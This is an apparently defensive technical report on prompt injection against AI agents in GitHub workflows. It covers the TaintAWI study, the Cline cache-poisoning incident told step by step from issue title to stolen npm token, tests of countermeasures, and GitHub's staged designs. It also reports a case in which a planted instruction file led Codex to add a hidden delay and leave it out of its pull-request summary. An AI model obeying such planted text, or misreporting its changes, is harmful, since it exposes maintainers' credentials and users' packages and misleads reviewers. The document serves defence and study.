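Splitting the work means the agent has no permission to edit issues, but the second job still edits them based on the agent's answer. A bad answer does little damage because the script takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so a hostile issue can only affect its own labels.

In Google's example workflow for Gemini CLI, an agent sorted a batch of issues and returned an issue number and a set of labels for each. The workflow's script checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to the batch, so an attacker could use one hostile issue to change the labels on any other issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example or a close variant. Google has since corrected the example.

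A template in GitHub's own starter collection was more dangerous. It used a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary between quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would then run the rest as a command. A stranger could therefore carry out ordinary script injection by getting the model to write the right characters. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows the researchers flagged still used the old version.

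The established remedy for script injection is to pass the text as a plain value, and this works just as well when a model wrote the text. It doesn't make the model's answer true or appropriate, so the script also has to check the answer against a fixed list or format. Wang and colleagues also advise giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the issue's text with a tool. That may lower the text's priority in the prompt, but the later script still needs its own check.

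### Tracing text through a workflow

To look for both patterns, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data an attacker controls and follows the marks wherever the data goes:

1. The program turns the workflow into a graph that links triggers, prompts, outputs, scripts and jobs.
2. It marks the fields that strangers can write, such as an issue's title.
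3. It follows the marks along the links and records a prompt-to-agent path if one reaches an agent's prompt.
4. If a mark reaches any model's prompt, it marks the model's answer too and keeps going. It records a prompt-to-script path if the answer reaches an operation that can change something.
5. It discards paths that a stranger can't start, for instance because the workflow requires write access.

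Conventional taint analysis can't trace text past the prompt, because no code copies the issue's words into the model's answer. TaintAWI treats the whole answer as tainted if any part of the prompt came from a stranger. Without this rule, it found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers confirmed. It does not count an instruction to ignore injections as a safeguard.

The program also needs a list of which settings of a component feed the prompt and which outputs the model writes. The researchers had a language model classify these for the 1,033 components they collected, and its answers matched their own in 95.9% of the fields they checked. They found that 453 components accept a prompt and 371 offer model-written output, while only 21 can check who is calling.

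### What the researchers confirmed

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows scanned | 13,392 |
| Workflows with a path from a stranger's text to a possible effect | 881 |
| Of these, workflows with an effective check on who starts them | 362 |
| Remaining workflows, which TaintAWI reported | 519 |
| Cases the researchers confirmed as exploitable | 496 |
| Confirmed cases that nobody had reported before | 343 |

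"Confirmed" means that the researchers reviewed the case by hand and judged that an outsider could exploit it under their assumptions. They describe no live attacks on these workflows, and an attack could still fail if the model does not follow the planted instruction or a missing secret stops the run. The 95.6% precision they report is the share of the program's findings that survived this review, so it does not measure how often attacks would work.

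The confirmed cases also vary in severity. In 391 of them, the stranger's text could influence a change on GitHub, which may be as minor as a wrong label. In 307, it could influence a shell command or another tool. Some cases are in both groups.

Most of the cases involve no agent. GitHub's ai-inference component, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the text, accounts for 393 of the 496. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each component gives very different rates:

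| Component | Checks the caller by default | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Projects use these components for different tasks, so the default check probably explains only part of the difference. Still, an owner who considers a text-only component safe because it has no tools overlooks the most common pattern in the study.

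Wang and colleagues compared their scanner, TaintAWI, with four others, none of which found more than 78 of the 496 cases. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its reports. When they reviewed 400 findings that only the other scanners had reported, they found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

The researchers prioritized disclosing 187 of the 343 new cases, which were in repositories that had stars (users' bookmarks) or at least one successful workflow run. The other 156 were presumably in repositories with neither, so many may never have run. Of the 187, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to open one. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. The low response rate is little indication of whether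 the remaining reports were correct.

### The Cline incident

The study stops at the first harmful operation and leaves out poisoned caches, which attackers can use without a language model. In the Cline incident, a poisoned cache was the suspected link between a triage agent and a release job.

Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to triage new issues. Anyone could start it, and it could run shell commands. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow's permissions only let it read the code and write issues. An owner who reviewed only those permissions would have seen little risk to releases.

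The security researcher Adnan Khan found a way from that workflow to Cline's publishing credentials, described in adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*. It depended on the cache, where GitHub stores downloaded libraries so that later jobs can reuse them. The triage workflow and the nightly release workflow both ran on the default branch and therefore shared a cache:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title leads the agent to install a package, and the installation runs the attacker's code on the runner.
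2. That code fills the cache past its 10 GB limit, so GitHub deletes the older, legitimate entries.
3. The code saves altered libraries under the names that the release workflow looks for.
4. The release workflow loads them that night, and the attacker's code runs in a job that holds the publishing tokens.
5. The attacker uses a stolen token to publish a package under Cline's name.

The tokens for nightly test versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install. Two of the registries tied a token to the publisher, and the third, npm, tied it to a package that Cline used for both kinds of release.

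Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline, but received no substantive reply. Khan published the details on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and started replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for two registries but deleted the wrong token for npm. The maintainers checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one.

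On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. But one npm token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version was identical to the previous release except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked that token.

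Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to its release workflow on GitHub, but someone with an npm token could upload a package without going through the workflow.

Much of the route from issue to package is still unproven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title can make the agent run outside code | Khan reproduced this in a copy of the repository |
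| Someone tampered with the release workflow's cache | Failed runs from 31 January to 3 February bore signs of Khan's own public test tool |
| The tampering began with an issue | Khan considered this the most obvious route but could not confirm it |
| The attacker took the npm token from the release job | Cline describes how this could have happened, without tracing it |
| Someone published a package with the token | Cline confirmed it |

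The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is similarly cautious, and states only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the triage workflow.

The part of the attack that Khan reproduced shows that average success rates can mislead. Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Yet in Khan's copy of the repository, the agent ran the outside code in every test, although Khan does not say how many tests there were.

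Cline has since removed caches from its publishing workflows and switched npm publishing to federated login. When it replaces other credentials, it now tests that the old ones no longer work.

### Caches and artifacts after Cline

The permissions block did not control access to the cache. GitHub describes the branch, rather than the workflow, as the main security boundary for caches, so a triage job and a release job on the same branch could share cached files even if their tokens had different permissions.

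In June, GitHub restricted which jobs can write to the default branch's cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can read that cache but not write to it if the job runs in the default branch's context and someone other than a collaborator can cause the event that triggers it. A job triggered by opening an issue appears to meet both conditions, although the announcement doesn't name that event.

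Under GitHub's new rule, scheduled workflows keep write access because strangers can't trigger them. But an agent that runs hourly to sort the latest issues still reads text written by strangers. If it can run commands, an attacker may still be able to reach more privileged jobs through the cache. The rule doesn't account for who wrote the text an agent reads, even though the risk depends on it.

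GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises treating files restored from a cache as untrusted input. A release job that runs code from those files can hardly follow that advice, so Khan recommends that jobs with publishing credentials not use a cache. Without one, the build takes a few minutes longer.

Artifacts, files that a job saves for other jobs or people to download, can carry untrusted text in the same way. A workflow with few permissions may test a stranger's pull request and save a report, which a more privileged workflow then downloads and posts. A script can handle the report safely by treating it only as data. But if the second workflow uses an agent to read the report, the text becomes part of the agent's prompt and may steer what the agent does.

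### How one workflow starts another

By default, a label or comment that a workflow adds doesn't start another workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that events caused with GITHUB_TOKEN generally create no new runs. GitHub made this rule to stop workflows from accidentally triggering themselves forever, but it also prevents many of the workflow chains that a prompt-injected agent could otherwise start.

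There are two exceptions. A workflow with write access to Actions or to contents can still start another through the events designed for that purpose. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, GitHub holds the resulting runs until someone with write access approves them.

This barrier doesn't apply if the workflow uses a personal access token or a GitHub App's installation token. GitHub's documentation recommends these tokens to owners who want one workflow to start another. In its example, a workflow labels new issues. Adding the label with GITHUB_TOKEN starts no other workflows, while adding it with a personal access token starts every workflow that runs when someone adds a label. Pull requests made with such a token also start their workflows without the approval step.

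The triage bot uses an installation token, so its labels can start other workflows. A coding agent that starts when a maintainer adds a label therefore has to reject labels from the triage bot.

Once the organisation has limited the bot to one public repository, the bot no longer needs an installation token. GITHUB_TOKEN can read that repository's code and write to its issues, and labels added with it won't trigger other workflows. With GITHUB_TOKEN, though, the bot loses its separate name. Its output can also still reach a more privileged job, because a scheduled script may read a label an hour later and act on it.

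### Bots that approve other bots

A required approval offers little protection if another bot can supply it. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators stop workflow approvals from counting, but left them counting by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. An older organisation may therefore still require one review and have a workflow that can provide it.

Tests are a separate safeguard, but for a long time they didn't run on some bots' changes. Pull requests from GitHub's shared Actions bot didn't start workflows, so maintainers could accidentally merge them untested. According to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026), a person with write access has been able to approve the tests since June. Workflows on pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent also need approval, but a setting described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval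 for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) lets administrators remove that requirement to get test results sooner. Those tests run code that the agent has just written, possibly in jobs that hold secrets.

Some owners might use a second agent as the reviewer. Two reviewers are much safer than one only if they fail independently, and agents that read the same pull request may both follow the same planted text. In the competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so a second agent with a different model would have let many of them through. Those attacks didn't target pairs of reviewers, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they would be far lower if the models failed independently. A bot's approval can give a maintainer useful information, but it shouldn't count towards the required number of approvals.

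### Permissions over a chain of jobs

An owner can estimate the worst case by adding up permissions along the chain. Write *P*(*j*) for the permissions and credentials of job *j*, and *R*(*a*) for the agent's own job *a* together with every job that its output can influence, directly or through other jobs. The most that a stranger could achieve by steering the agent is then limited to

⋃ *P*(*j*), for all *j* in *R*(*a*),

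which means everything that any job in the chain is allowed to do. For Cline's triage agent, *P*(*a*) covered reading code and writing issues, plus the key for the model. *R*(*a*) also included the nightly release job, so the total included publishing to three registries.

This limit often overstates what the agent can do. If the next job accepts only labels from a fixed list and takes the issue number from GitHub, the agent can influence only the choice of labels, even if that job has permission to do more. The owner therefore has to examine each connection as well as each token. For a triage bot, that means finding the workflows that start on a label or comment, the scripts that read labels later, and the jobs that load files the bot's job could have saved.

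The set *R*(*a*) can also grow without any change to the bot's prompt, permissions or workflow file. For example, a colleague may add a workflow that publishes a new version whenever an issue gets the label "ready". If the triage bot can apply that label with an installation token, a stranger's issue may then be able to trigger a release.

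## Designs that separate reading from acting

A public triage bot has to read strangers' text and then change something on the platform. In GitHub's newer designs, the agent reads the text and proposes a change, and a separate job or a person decides whether it takes effect. A stranger can still influence the proposal, so the protection depends on what that job or person checks.

### The triage bot in GitHub Agentic Workflows

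In Agentic Workflows, the owner describes a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow with several jobs. Rojas reports that GitHub made the system generally available on free and paid plans on 28 October 2026. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the system's security architecture, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

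Suppose the organisation moves its triage bot to this system, in one public repository. A new issue then goes through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks the role of the person who opened the issue and sanitises the incoming text.
2. The agent starts in its own container, with read-only access to the repository.
3. The agent reads the issue and the code through GitHub tools that run in a different container. That container holds the GitHub token, and the agent's does not.
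4. When the agent calls its model, the request passes through a proxy that holds the model provider's key. A firewall blocks connections to addresses the owner hasn't approved.
5. The agent proposes two labels and a reply. The system stores them as safe outputs, which are proposed writes that have not yet changed anything on GitHub.
6. After the agent exits, software compares the proposals with the owner's limits, and a threat-detection job asks a model to look for signs of an attack.
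7. If the proposals pass, a separate job with write access applies the labels and posts the reply.

Step 4 removes the weakness that Microsoft found in the Claude Code Action, where a file-reading tool could read the environment of a process that held the key. Here the agent's process never has the key, so reading its environment cannot expose it.

GitHub gives the agent in the container read-only access to the runner's whole file system, except for selected folders, which it covers with empty ones. The agent can therefore read anything GitHub has not covered. The design avoids reinstalling the compilers and other programs that coding agents need and the runner already has, which would be slow and require more firewall exceptions. GitHub calls this a trade-off between security and usefulness.

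The owner's limits in the sixth step cover what kinds of write the agent may propose, how many, and what the text may contain. For instance, an owner can allow one comment and no pull requests, and have the software strip web addresses from the comment. If the agent follows a stranger's request to comment on every open issue, the software discards every comment over the limit.

These protections apply only to writes that go through safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover write permissions an owner grants directly or custom jobs an owner adds. If an owner finds safe outputs too restrictive and gives the agent's job write access to issues, the agent can write to them without these protections, as in an ordinary workflow.

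Staging also may not keep a rejected proposal secret. The jobs pass the agent's output along as artifacts, which any signed-in user can normally download from a public repository. An owner whose agent reads confidential material should therefore check what the workflow saves.

According to Rojas, GitHub's system also caps spending at 1,000 AI credits, or $10, per run by default. That would limit the bill from one huge issue, but a stranger can open more than one, and a hundred runs at the cap would cost $1,000.

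### Integrity filtering

Safe outputs restrict what leaves the agent. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a restriction on what goes in. GitHub Next thinks filters that look for malicious wording need constant updating because attackers learn to rephrase. Integrity filtering checks who wrote the text and whether the project has accepted it, regardless of its wording.

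The filter sits between the agent and its GitHub tools. When the agent fetches an issue or comment, the filter assigns it one of five levels and removes it if the level is too low. The model never sees the removed item, and the software logs the removal. GitHub defines the levels as follows:

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
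| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches of the same public repository; everything in a private repository; trusted bots such as Dependabot |
| Unapproved | Text by people GitHub lists as contributors or first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including text by people with no earlier connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by users the owner has blocked |

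By default, the agent sees only items at the approved level or above in public repositories, while private repositories have no filter. The current setting replaced a simpler one called lockdown in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026).

The default filter level would hide most of the issues the triage bot is meant to handle. GitHub suggests the `unapproved` level for community triage, but that still excludes people with no connection to the project, which usually includes users reporting a first bug. To handle their reports, the owner has to lower the filter to `none`. GitHub's *Example*, a sample set-up for maintaining an open-source repository, presents the filter and safe outputs as complementary protections, so a bot set to `none` relies mainly on safe outputs. GitHub advises against applying the workflow's output directly without review at that level.

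The chosen level covers everything the agent fetches, so lowering it to let in the new issue also lets in a comment that someone planted in an old thread. The default is much better for a coding agent that works from maintainers' instructions.

Maintainers can raise or lower the trust level of individual items. An owner can choose one label that promotes an issue to approved and another that demotes it regardless of its author's role. Another feature, off by default, promotes an item when a trusted person reacts with a thumbs-up or a heart. That seems a poor signal, since people often give a bug report a thumbs-up to mean that they have the same bug.

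The owner should leave the label that promotes an issue out of the triage bot's permitted list, because otherwise the text of a stranger's issue may lead the bot to apply the label. None of GitHub's documented rules for setting an item's level depends on when the text last changed, so an author might be able to edit an issue after a maintainer has promoted it and keep the higher level.

The author's role also doesn't reliably show where the text came from. If a maintainer pastes a user's error log into a comment, the filter gives the log the maintainer's trust level. It treats Dependabot as trusted, although outsiders can prompt Dependabot to act. Still, an attacker can't change the filter's decision by rewording an issue.

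### Fixed rules and judgements

GitHub describes its operation filtering, content moderation and secret removal as deterministic, meaning the same proposal always gets the same result. A fixed rule can be wrong, but an owner can find out in advance what it will do. The threat-detection job, by contrast, relies on a model.

The difference becomes clear if the owner gives the agent's GitHub tools a token that covers private repositories, as Noma's researchers did in GitLost.

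| Limit | What decides | Effect when the token can also read private code |
|---|---|---|
| Container and key proxy | Fixed rule | Protects the keys, which the agent doesn't need for this leak |
| Firewall | Fixed rule | None, because the code leaves in the permitted reply |
| Integrity filter | Fixed rule | None once the owner admits strangers' issues |
| Kind and number of writes | Fixed rule | None, because one comment is enough |
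| Removal of links and secrets | Fixed rule | None for ordinary code, which is neither |
| List of repositories the tools may use | Fixed rule | Stops the leak, if the owner has set it |
| Threat detection | A model's judgement | Uncertain |
| Optional reviewer before the write job | A person's judgement | Uncertain |

Most of the fixed rules limit what the agent may change, and this leak involves no forbidden change, since the agent only posts one comment on the right issue. Apart from the list of repositories, only the two judgements address whether the comment's content should be public. The staged design therefore still needs a narrowly scoped read token.

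GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a job that starts automatically when a workflow uses safe outputs. The job gives a model the workflow's description, the agent's proposed text and any code changes, and has it check them for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If the model finds any of these, the workflow fails and applies nothing. It also applies nothing if the check itself breaks down.

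By default, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent. Its task is to find problems rather than to be helpful, so it may well catch what the agent missed. But a stranger who can influence the agent's reply can also influence what the detector reads. An owner can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners, though for a bot that only applies labels, a fixed list of labels is probably more useful than either.

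A check by a second model can also fail because of a simple coding mistake. GitHub's documentation from before the October release includes an example that passes the agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The example accepts the output if Llama Guard's answer contains the string "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains that string, the check would let flagged output through for any owner who copied the example.

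### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

The Copilot cloud agent writes code, so its owner can't restrict its output to a short list of permitted values. GitHub relies on a branch and a human reviewer instead.

Only people with write access can start the agent directly, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes text in HTML comments before the agent reads an issue, which blocks the method Guan used to hide instructions from the maintainer. If someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push only to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it can push only to a new branch that GitHub creates. The agent cannot run Git's push command itself, and the repository's branch rules apply to it.

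The agent opens its pull request as a draft and can't mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it. By default, the project's workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run, but administrators can turn off this requirement.

GitHub also prevents the person who asked for the pull request from approving it. Without this rule, a developer could get around a requirement for a second person's approval by having the agent write the change and then approving it themselves. Other coding agents may have this gap if they open pull requests through their own GitHub App, because the app is then the author and the usual ban on approving one's own pull request doesn't apply to the person who wrote the prompt.

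The agent's commits list the developer who requested the work as a co-author and link to the session log. Before finishing, the agent runs its code through GitHub's security analysis, checks new dependencies against a database of known flaws and scans for secrets. A firewall restricts its internet access to make leaks harder.

The branch works as a staging area for code, since nothing on it reaches users until a person merges it, but it does not keep confidential data private. On a public repository, anyone can read the branch as soon as the agent pushes to it, which is how the credentials in Guan's attack got out despite the firewall. Safe outputs, by contrast, hold text back until the checks have finished.

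Automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to events, keep most of these defaults:

- Events by people without write access do not start an automation unless its owner opts in.
- Workflows on the resulting pull request still wait for approval.
- GitHub attributes the work to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

No one looks at the task before an automation starts the agent. Someone who assigns an issue to Copilot has at least seen the issue, whereas the creator of an automation may have set it up months earlier. GitHub acknowledges that input from untrusted users could become part of the prompt and has the owner choose which tools each automation may use. It also notes that an issue or pull request opened by one automation could start another. An owner who lets strangers' events trigger an automation is in effect running a public triage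 bot and needs to choose its tools accordingly.

### The Claude and Codex actions

Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions each run as a step inside a job that the owner writes, so neither can impose a separate write job. The owner has to build that separation. The table combines the actions' main options with the settings that Isbarov and colleagues found in the companies' example workflows.

| | Claude Code Action | Codex Action |
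|---|---|---|
| Who can start it by default | People with write access | People with write access |
| Option that admits everyone | allowed_non_write_users | allow-users |
| Admitting bots | By name or with a wildcard | By name only |
| Limit on tools | A list of permitted tools and commands | A sandbox that still allows file reading |
| Tools in the example for reviewing pull requests | Reading the pull request and commenting on it | Whatever the sandbox allows |
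| Checkout token in that example | Saved on the runner | Saved on the runner |
| Instruction file it loads | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |

The examples matter because many owners copy them. Anthropic's review example is fairly restrictive, allowing only a short list of commands for viewing a pull request and commenting on it. Its issue-triage example had no limit on tools and let anyone start the agent, even though the risks suggest that triage should be the more restricted of the two. Google's example, by contrast, already configured the checkout step not to save its token.

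An owner can build a version of safe outputs with either action by splitting the work into two jobs, as OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex does. The second job would check the agent's labels against a permitted list before applying them.

Limits inside the agent's job have been harder to get right. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the companies' own repositories in their default configurations and repeatedly extracted secrets from Anthropic's. Meged, who doesn't consider Anthropic's fixes careless, could tell from each one where the boundary had moved. The secrets leaked because one check approved a command that looked safe and another published the output by default.

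Meged also found that Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured. The advisory that included this flaw had the highest possible severity rating. In Codex workflows where several stages share a folder, Meged found that a later stage could accept files from an earlier one as trusted. Splitting the work into stages therefore helps only if each stage treats what it receives as untrusted.

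### GitInject's test of countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues measured the drawbacks of several defences and how well they stop attacks. They tested each defence on five ordinary review tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, recognising a false alarm about secrets, checking that a fix works and spotting outdated documentation. They also tested each one against the nine of their eleven attacks that arrive through a pull request, and ran every scenario five times per defence.

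| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Checkout step doesn't save its token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misleading a review, theft of the Gemini key, running up the model bill |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misleading a review, running up the model bill |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both in the pull request's text, running up the model bill |
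| Review only for listed kinds of author | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can't merge the result |
| Cheap combination: unsaved token, fewer tools, no Markdown | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One misleading a review through the pull request's text, running up the model bill |
| Cheap combination plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

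Not saving the checkout token is the easiest choice, since it takes only one line in the workflow file. It stopped three attacks, and all five tasks still worked. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. It can't protect the Gemini key, because the checkout step never handles that key.

Restricting tools also stopped the theft of the Gemini key, since the attack needed a shell command, but it blocked the one task that legitimately needed a shell. It had no effect on attacks that mislead a review, because those need no tools.

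Removing Markdown files stopped every attack that used an instruction file, including the three that had misled a review. It also removes genuine documentation and legitimate changes to the instructions. The researchers recommend the cheap combination as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but this overstates its value. Every attack came from someone outside its list, and the filter blocks review of all pull requests from such people. That policy is sensible for some projects, but it excludes the people whose contributions the agent was meant to handle. It also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged.

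Based on these figures alone, an owner would choose only the author filter, which stops all nine attacks while the bot still completes four of five tasks. Adding the other combined measures loses another task and stops no more attacks. But those measures may stop attacks that the suite doesn't contain, such as one from a listed author's stolen account. The nine attacks can't show how much that protection is worth.

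A zero in the table does not show that a configuration is safe. The researchers chose the attacks rather than sampling them at random, so the results can't be used to estimate a general success rate. They also ran known attacks against each defence, whereas a real attacker would study the defence first and adapt. For example, an attacker who learned that a project removes Markdown files could switch to another format that the agent loads. Isbarov and colleagues present their figures only as coverage of this suite of attacks.

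The table is of little use for the triage bot, because the tests left out the two attacks that arrive through issues. To prevent those attacks, the researchers recommend letting only members or owners start the agent, which a public triage bot can't do. The triage bot can use their suggestion for limiting the model bill, which is to have the workflow measure the text's length before it calls the model and skip anything too long. However, this also rejects some genuine reports with long logs.

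### Tracking where data came from

Integrity filtering decides whether an agent may read an item, but it does not track the text after the agent has read it. Researchers have proposed designs that do, so that rules about the agent's actions can depend on where each value came from.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy and either allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

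For the triage bot, the program would be nearly the same every time. It would fetch the issue, have the second model choose labels, and apply them to that issue. A stranger's text could affect which labels the second model chooses, but it could not add a step that opens a private file, because the model that writes the steps never reads the issue.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one action after another. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy its source is and who may see it. When the agent reads something untrusted, its context becomes untrusted too, and a policy can then forbid consequential actions. To avoid blocking most useful work, FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable that the main model can pass on without reading.

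The rule for confidentiality is easy to write down. If a reply draws on sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the agent may post it only where

readers(reply) ⊆ readers(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*s*ₙ),

which means that everyone who can see the reply must already have the right to read every source. A public reply that draws on a private file breaks this rule however the attacker words the issue. Unlike the checks in the earlier table, it would stop a leak like GitLost even with an over-broad token.

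Software can't tell which sentences in a model's answer depend on which source. If the agent has opened a private file, the safe assumption is that everything it writes afterwards draws on that file, so a rule against publishing private data also blocks harmless public replies. CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by keeping values separate, but a task such as "find the cause of this bug" tends to mix them again.

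Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Costa and colleagues found that hiding text in variables let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely. These results are encouraging for office tasks such as handling email and bookings, but they are weaker evidence about repositories because AgentDojo does not simulate a runner with credentials.

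Neither design can check whether a permitted value is correct. If the issue leads the second model to label a genuine security report "duplicate", the label is wrong even though it has a known origin and goes to a permitted place. Someone also has to write the policies, and frequent permission requests will train the user to agree. Coding agents are a harder case than triage bots because what they should do next often depends on what they have just read, so no model can write the whole program beforehand.

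GitHub's integrity filter is the feature most similar to these designs on repository platforms in 2026. Its log entries are tagged DIFC, the usual abbreviation for decentralised information flow control, which FIDES also draws on. The filter applies the idea coarsely, by removing whole items before the model reads them. This makes it much less flexible than CaMeL and FIDES, but it needs no change to the agent. In *Under the hood*, GitHub said it planned further rules based on whether a repository is public or private, which would bring the filter closer to the confidentiality rule above.

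### Human review of the output

All of these designs leave some decisions to a person. Agentic Workflows lets an owner require a review before any write job runs, and a person must review Copilot's pull requests before they merge. These reviewers can see what the agent proposes to do, which they couldn't if they approved the run before it started.

A reviewer can catch problems that are visible in the output, such as a pasted file, a link to an unfamiliar site or a label that clearly doesn't fit. To catch problems in code, the reviewer has to read the actual changes. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated project in which NVIDIA's security team had a malicious library write an instruction file. The file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave it out of the pull request's summary. A reviewer could have found the delay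 by reading the changed lines, but not by relying on the summary. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk a compromised library already poses.

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. If the triage bot leaves the security label off a report, a reviewer who sees only the proposed labels has no sign that anything is wrong. The same is true when a code review agent doesn't mention a flaw. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the original issue or code and form an independent opinion, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. A maintainer could do this for a random sample of issues, which would reveal a bot that often misses security reports but probably wouldn't catch a single targeted attack.

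Review also takes time, and its quality falls with repetition. If the bot handles 100 issues a day and a maintainer spends one minute on each proposal, review takes 100 minutes a day. If one issue in 1,000 is hostile, the maintainer sees one about every ten days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless proposals. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people in this position start to approve risky actions without reading them.

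NVIDIA's approach lets fixed rules handle ordinary cases and asks a person only when an action would break a rule. It asks every time, without reusing earlier approvals. A triage bot could apply labels from a fixed list automatically but wait for approval before closing an issue. If 5 of the 100 daily proposals would close an issue, the maintainer's daily review time falls to five minutes, and each request is unusual enough to deserve a look.

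Code review is harder to reduce, and there is more of it to do. According to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, GitHub's annual report found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. We can't tell from this figure how carefully people read those drafts or whether the total number of pull requests grew, but it suggests that reviewers now spend much of their time on text that no colleague wrote.

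GitHub has begun to automate this step too. Its *Copilot code review* announces that the reviewing agent can now approve a pull request. An owner who requires one approval before merging should check whether Copilot's counts. If it does, one agent can write a change and another can approve it, leaving a person only to press the merge button.
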